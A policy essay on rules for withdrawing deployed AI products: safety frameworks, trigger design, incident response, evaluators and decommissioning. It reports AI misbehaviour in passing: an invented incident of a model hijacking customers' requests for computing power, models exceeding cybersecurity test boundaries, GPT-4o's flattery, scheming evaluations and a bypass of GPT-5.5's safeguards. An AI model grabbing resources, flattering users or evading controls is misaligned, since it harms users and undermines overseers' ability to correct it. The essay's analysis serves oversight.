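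The framework a developer must follow under California's SB 53 may not be its best-known one. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to cover SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI models. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The companies' more ambitious promises may therefore remain voluntary. A duty to comply with a framework also doesn't by itself prevent a company from changing it.

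The fines are much smaller than the cost of leaving. In the chemical plant example, leaving cost $170 million, including lost revenue. A single $1 million fine for staying would lower the threshold for leaving only from 5.7% to 5.6%, and a court would have to find 170 violations for the fines to match that cost. If each day of continued service counted as a violation, the company would reach that number in less than six months. The definition of "violation" is unsettled, and it therefore matters more than the size of the fine.

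The EU's code addresses a different weakness by calling for companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. A company that follows the code has to write down a threshold before it has a product to defend.

### Broken promises and revised ones

A company breaks a promise if the agreed condition arises and the company doesn't act as it said it would. Changing the promise beforehand doesn't break it, although people who relied on the original promise may still have a complaint.

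In 2024, Anthropic broke a small promise by finishing a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. To its credit, it disclosed the delay. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The new interval may be better, but Anthropic loosened the commitment after failing to meet it.

Stelling and colleagues describe a more serious case at xAI, which had committed to share its models' test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that usually reports them. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cybersecurity tests. xAI then left those thresholds out of the final framework, published in August, though it could reply that a draft isn't a promise.

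By its own account, Anthropic revised its pledge to pause before the pledge applied. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that its Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and too subjective. It replaced its old policy with the revised one two weeks later. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it was dealing with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6 anyway, so the change doesn't seem to have spared it that work.

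Anthropic has since redefined the research threshold twice. Under the July definition, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace holds steady. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives no reason to expect an acceleration, which is what the threshold is meant to catch. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it while its models were getting harder to distinguish from ones that would cross the threshold.

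Google's ban on weapons work differs from the earlier examples because the company had passed up a chance at Pentagon business, partly to follow its principles, before it removed the ban.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. They need the old text, the new text, the date of each change and the reason for it. Anthropic publishes all of these.

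## How triggers and exit plans could be built

The published frameworks mostly tell a developer when to hold a model back, so a developer that wants a rule for withdrawing one has to write it almost from scratch. The core of such a rule is a trigger, an observable condition, fixed in advance, that requires a stated action. A complete trigger has seven parts:

- an indicator, which is what somebody measures
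- a threshold, the value at which the rule applies
- a standard of evidence, or how sure people must be that the indicator has reached the threshold
- a deadline for acting
- a default action, which follows if nobody decides anything
- a decision maker, who carries out the default or may override it
- conditions for return.

O'Brien and colleagues give an example about biological weapons. The trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires similar skills to design. The company then calls an emergency meeting and limits the model to approved safety-critical customers. Everyone else goes back to the previous model until the company has fixed the problem. The example includes no deadline for the meeting and no named decision-maker. If the plan had a default action, the company would move customers to the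 older model first and meet afterwards.

### Two invented triggers

The first trigger below is for a companion chatbot. The second is for a contract that lets a ministry use a model to translate and summarise documents but forbids using it for mass surveillance.

| Part | Companion chatbot | Ministry contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | Conversations in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or discourages a distressed user from seeking help | Use of the model on the messages of people whom no court order names, or refusal of an inspection |
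| Threshold | 10 or more in a weekly random sample of 10,000 conversations with distressed users | One such programme, or a refusal lasting 14 days |
| Standard of evidence | Two of three outside clinicians agree on each conversation; nobody has to prove that a user came to harm | A security-cleared inspector finds the use more likely than not; a press report is enough to start an inspection but not to end access |
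| Deadline | 24 hours after the count | 21 days to inspect, then 48 hours to act |
| Default action | Restore the last version that passed, or suspend the chatbot if there is none; withdraw it if no repair passes within 60 days | End access for the unit responsible; withdraw from the whole contract if the ministry moves the work elsewhere or still refuses inspection after 30 days |
| Decision maker | A safety executive whose pay doesn't depend on the product; a board committee can delay the action once, for 48 hours, and must publish its reasons | A board committee; the account's managers give evidence but don't vote |
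| Conditions for return | Six or fewer such conversations in each of two new samples from a limited trial | An inspector confirms that the ministry has deleted the records it made, and returns every three months |

The chatbot trigger could miss a danger concentrated in a small group. Suppose heavy users account for one sampled conversation in a hundred, and the chatbot goes wrong in 2% of theirs but in only 0.01% of everyone else's. The weekly sample will contain about three bad conversations on average, far below the threshold, even though heavy users face a serious risk. The company would need a separate sample and threshold for them. The software used to find distressed users may also miss those who hide their distress. Restoring an older version of the chatbot won't help if it has the same fault. And the clinicians would read intimate conversations, which many users would refuse to allow.

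The ministry could also evade the trigger deliberately. During a three-week inspection, it could find another supplier and copy its records, much as Unit 8200 reportedly moved its recordings. It could declare the logs secret, or obtain one court order naming thousands of people. If the model runs on the ministry's own servers, the developer can't end access. A licence that expires every 90 days unless the developer renews it would let the developer do so, but the Pentagon objected to Anthropic partly because it feared that a supplier might disable its model during a war. The ministry and the developer would have to settle this before signing.

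### If-then commitments and the four stages of a response

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form of such promises. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay development or release if it needs more time to add them. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. People can agree on what to do if a model gains this capability even if they disagree about when, or whether, that will happen.

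A model in use may already have the capability, so the developer has to tie its promise to the safeguards instead. It promises to stop the service if a safeguard fails and it can't repair that safeguard by a set date.

A trigger also needs people who watch the indicator and know how to act. O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage process from cybersecurity:

1. **Prepare.** The developer works out how its model could cause serious harm, sets triggers, assigns responsibilities, trains staff and arranges substitutes with customers.
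2. **Monitor.** It keeps testing the live model, watches how people use it, follows news and user reports, and separates real incidents from false alarms.
3. **Execute.** It contains the harm, for instance by closing an attacker's account, and then tackles the cause. It warns governments, other developers and the customers who most need a substitute.
4. **Recover.** It repairs and retests the model, ideally with outsiders, then restores it or gives it up, and finds out why it missed the danger.

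In one of their invented incidents, a model hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power for its own task. Customers mark many answers as unsatisfactory, and when the share passes 3%, an automatic limit cuts off all but essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without further permission. The team learns only later that the model itself was responsible. It could act before it understood the cause because the company had decided in advance who had the authority to do so.

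O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic responses where people would react too slowly. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour because of a software fault. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press found that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release.

### Pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) extends the if-then idea to several companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development and notifies the others, which pause related work. They study the danger, add precautions and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The companies could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, or hire the same auditor and promise to pause when a model fails the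 auditor's tests. A law could also require them to pause.

If the scheme covered products in use, it would answer much of the replacement argument, because a rival with the same fault would have to stop as well. But it could look like a cartel under competition law, especially if the companies signed an agreement. Using the same auditor doesn't remove this problem if the companies have agreed among themselves to obey it, though a legal duty to pause would remove most of it. Warning one another about a fault is easier to defend than agreeing on how each company will respond, but O'Brien and colleagues note that even sharing triggers must not violate antitrust law.

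Without a law, each company could adopt its own rule. After a credible warning, it would test its product for the reported fault within, say, three days and suspend the product if it had the fault. The company wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals, because the rule wouldn't depend on what they did.

### Who should decide

| Who decides | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product team | Knows the system and can act within minutes | Believes in the product and may lose by its closure |
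| Separate executive | Can act within hours and has no launch to defend | Usually answers to a chief executive who may want to stay |
| Board committee | Can overrule managers | Meets seldom and depends on managers for information |
| Outside evaluator | Has no product to defend | Sees only what its access allows, and the company may choose and pay it |
| Regulator | Can bind every supplier | May act slowly or for political reasons |

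The experiments on failing products support giving the decision to someone who never believed in the product, which is a reason not to leave it to the product team. But the team may be the first to see a fault, so a company can let many people stop a system but only a few restart it. O'Brien and colleagues describe the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line halt it. Amazon gives its customer support staff a similar power to pull a product after reports of defects.

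Vaccine trials offer a fuller model. When a participant falls seriously ill, the investigator tells the company, which informs the regulator and an independent safety board. The trial pauses if either the company or the board is worried. The board then investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its advice. This can be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its COVID-19 trials.

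A developer could let security staff suspend a product, have a separate executive decide whether to extend the suspension, and leave permanent withdrawal to a board committee. OpenAI's nonprofit may already have the formal power to make such decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says safety and security are the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control after the company's restructuring. But formal control is of little use if the nonprofit hears about a danger only from the managers it is supposed to oversee.

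Outside evaluators can give a second opinion, but only if they can test the product that customers will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly check the final version. An evaluator in that position can report a problem but can't confirm that it has been fixed, so it shouldn't be the one to certify that the conditions for return have been met.

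### Embedded evaluators, the accord and safety cases

Access for evaluators improved in autumn 2026. At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so an auditor's finding wouldn't oblige a company to withdraw anything.

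Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted terms that gave them strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

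Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute the redactions publicly.

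Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, another evaluator, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

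OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

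Critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo must involve the company before talking substantively with staff it hasn't pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A more basic limitation is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

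These arrangements also mostly address a problem other than withdrawal. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models in training and internal use. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, which protects privacy but would prevent it from counting harmful conversations for a chatbot trigger. The published accounts describe powers to investigate and report, but not to stop a deployment.

Evaluators need time as well as access. Three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, and the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

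OpenAI has also called for developers to produce a safety case before they continue training a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than on critics.

The same requirement could apply to deployments. A chatbot's permission to operate might lapse every six months unless the company approved a new safety case, so keeping the model running would require a decision.

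A safety case is only as good as its evidence. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that found many tests for scheming, meaning secret misbehaviour by a model, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. A company could assemble a long safety case from such tests and learn little about its product. Someone outside the product team would need to be able to reject the safety case.

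### Making it cheaper to leave

A developer has the most control before launch over how damaging a later withdrawal would be. It can open a product to a small group first, and admit more users only after deciding, on a date set in advance, to continue. It can also refuse customers who would be in danger if the service stopped, unless they have a tested backup. O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back on an older model, ordinary software or human operators. For some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they think it may be safer to keep AI out than to plan for its failure.

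In the chemical plant example, an overnight shutdown that did $500 million of damage raised the threshold for leaving to about 21%. If the company spends $10 million on rehearsed manual controls that reduce the cost of a sudden exit to $80 million, the threshold falls to about 6.7%. A sudden exit would then cost $420 million less, so the preparation pays for itself if the chance of needing one is above about 2.4%.

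Contracts can remove other obstacles to withdrawal. They should allow the developer to suspend service for safety reasons without breaching the agreement, exempt such suspensions from uptime guarantees, state in advance what refunds customers will get, and require customers to maintain their backups. For contested uses, the developer also needs a right to inspect. Each unit of the customer should have separate access, so that the developer can cut off one without cutting off the rest.

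The amount of notice a developer gives should depend on why it is withdrawing. A contract can promise 90 days' notice for ordinary retirement and none for serious misuse, so that a customer like Unit 8200 has less time to prepare. When a dangerous model must be withdrawn quickly, O'Brien and colleagues would contact safety-critical customers first, including companies that run mental health apps. People who rely on a companion chatbot arguably belong in that group too.

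These precautions make a product slower to sell, and a rival that skips them may look more convenient. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could share the cost of withdrawals through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do for large losses. The fund would need strict rules, because a company that expects others to pay for its withdrawals has less reason to test carefully before launch.

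### What remains after a withdrawal

Switching a system off doesn't undo its effects. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, sorts what remains into six kinds:

- distrust of the institution
- responsibility that nobody has accepted
- lost human skills
- records that still contain the system's classifications
- procedures that still assume its outputs
- harm to particular people that nobody has put right.

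The paper proposes a thirteen-step decommissioning protocol that starts with defining the withdrawal trigger. The organisation then preserves the system's outputs and decision logs, and records what people actually used it for. Next, it reviews incidents and near misses, checks its data and procedures, and finds out whether staff can still do the work themselves. It then sets up a process for appeals and compensation, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, makes the repairs, explains publicly what went wrong, and records the lessons. Each step requires evidence that an auditor could check, such as a comparison of procedures before and after withdrawal.

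The Dutch benefits scandal shows why this matters. The tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Frimpong's other case, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it penalised women's applications, is weaker evidence because, as Frimpong acknowledges, nobody outside the company knows whether the tool kept influencing recruiters afterwards.

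The protocol suits systems that make decisions about people, and the organisation using the system would do much of the work. A developer could help by keeping the logs and telling customers which outputs to recheck. Preserving every chatbot conversation would create a new privacy risk, so a developer might keep only those relevant to an incident or claim and let users delete the rest.

Frimpong doubts that organisations will adopt the protocol voluntarily, because it requires them to produce evidence that others could use against them. Frimpong therefore proposes that regulators or large customers require it, with some protection for honest disclosure, as in aviation. That protection should cover the act of reporting a fault but should not block compensation claims, because the people harmed would then have to bear their own losses.

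### Objections to fixed rules

Once a company ties a product's closure to an indicator, staff have a reason to record fewer incidents, and patient attackers can space out their activity to avoid triggering an alarm. The company can have outsiders count the incidents, check random samples of the cases that staff dismissed, and use several indicators. These measures make manipulation harder but can't prevent it entirely.

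A company can also change the threshold, as developers have done with their frameworks. One safeguard would be to let the company tighten a trigger immediately but loosen it only 90 days after publishing the change. A threshold that was too strict would then stay in force for those 90 days, so the company would need a way to grant a narrow, public exception.

False alarms hurt users and lead staff to ignore warnings. Suppose a sound version of the companion chatbot produces an average of four bad conversations per 10,000. By chance alone, a weekly sample of 10,000 will contain ten or more about 0.8% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm in a given year is about one in three. If a faulty update raises the true rate to 12 per 10,000, the trigger has a 76% chance of catching it in the first week. Requiring a second sample to also reach ten would cut the yearly chance of a false alarm to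 less than 1%, but it would lower the chance of catching the faulty update in the first week to about 57%.

The better solution is to require more evidence for more disruptive actions. The company could restore an older version after the first bad sample, since that disrupts users only a little, and suspend the chatbot only after a second. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend low thresholds for gentle measures and high ones for a shutdown.

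Rivals or campaigners might set off a trigger by flooding a chatbot with staged conversations. Developers still shouldn't ignore every provoked failure, because criminals provoke failures too. OpenAI (2026) describes incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of external cybersecurity tests, some of which deliberately use weakened safeguards. Such an incident is evidence of what a model can do, but it shouldn't count towards the rate of harm in ordinary use. When defining a trigger, the developer should specify in advance what each test result can be used for.

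Fixed rules also work badly for new dangers, and OpenAI's rules did not cover GPT-4o's flattery. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want staff to be able to act even when no threshold has been reached. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company did this with a model designed for long tasks. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures its tests had missed, paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. The model had few users and no paying customers, so stopping was easier than it would have been with a public product. Judgement can add reasons for stopping, but if managers could also use it to cancel a trigger, the rule would not bind them.

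### What anyone has tried

| Proposal | Evidence by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Rules imposed in advance, new decision makers | Experiments with invented business cases, none about a dangerous AI product |
| Fast shutdown and substitute models | Used during the Fable 5 suspension, when few customers had come to depend on the model |
| Four-stage response | Established in cybersecurity; O'Brien and colleagues illustrate it for AI with invented incidents |
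| If-then commitments | Written into company frameworks, mostly for training and release |
| Coordinated pausing | No group of developers has carried it out |
| Embedded evaluators | Early access at Anthropic and short pilots at OpenAI |
| Safety cases as a condition for continuing | Familiar from other hazardous industries; for AI developers, still mostly a proposal |
| Decommissioning protocol | Untested; Frimpong applies its ideas to two past cases and leaves its indicators for others to validate |

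Developers could test some of this cheaply with drills. A company could send its staff a realistic but fictitious incident report and measure how long the report takes to reach someone with authority to act. It could also switch a few consenting customers to their backup for an hour and see what breaks. These drills would expose missing phone numbers and backups that don't work, but they can't show whether a board would give up a profitable product.
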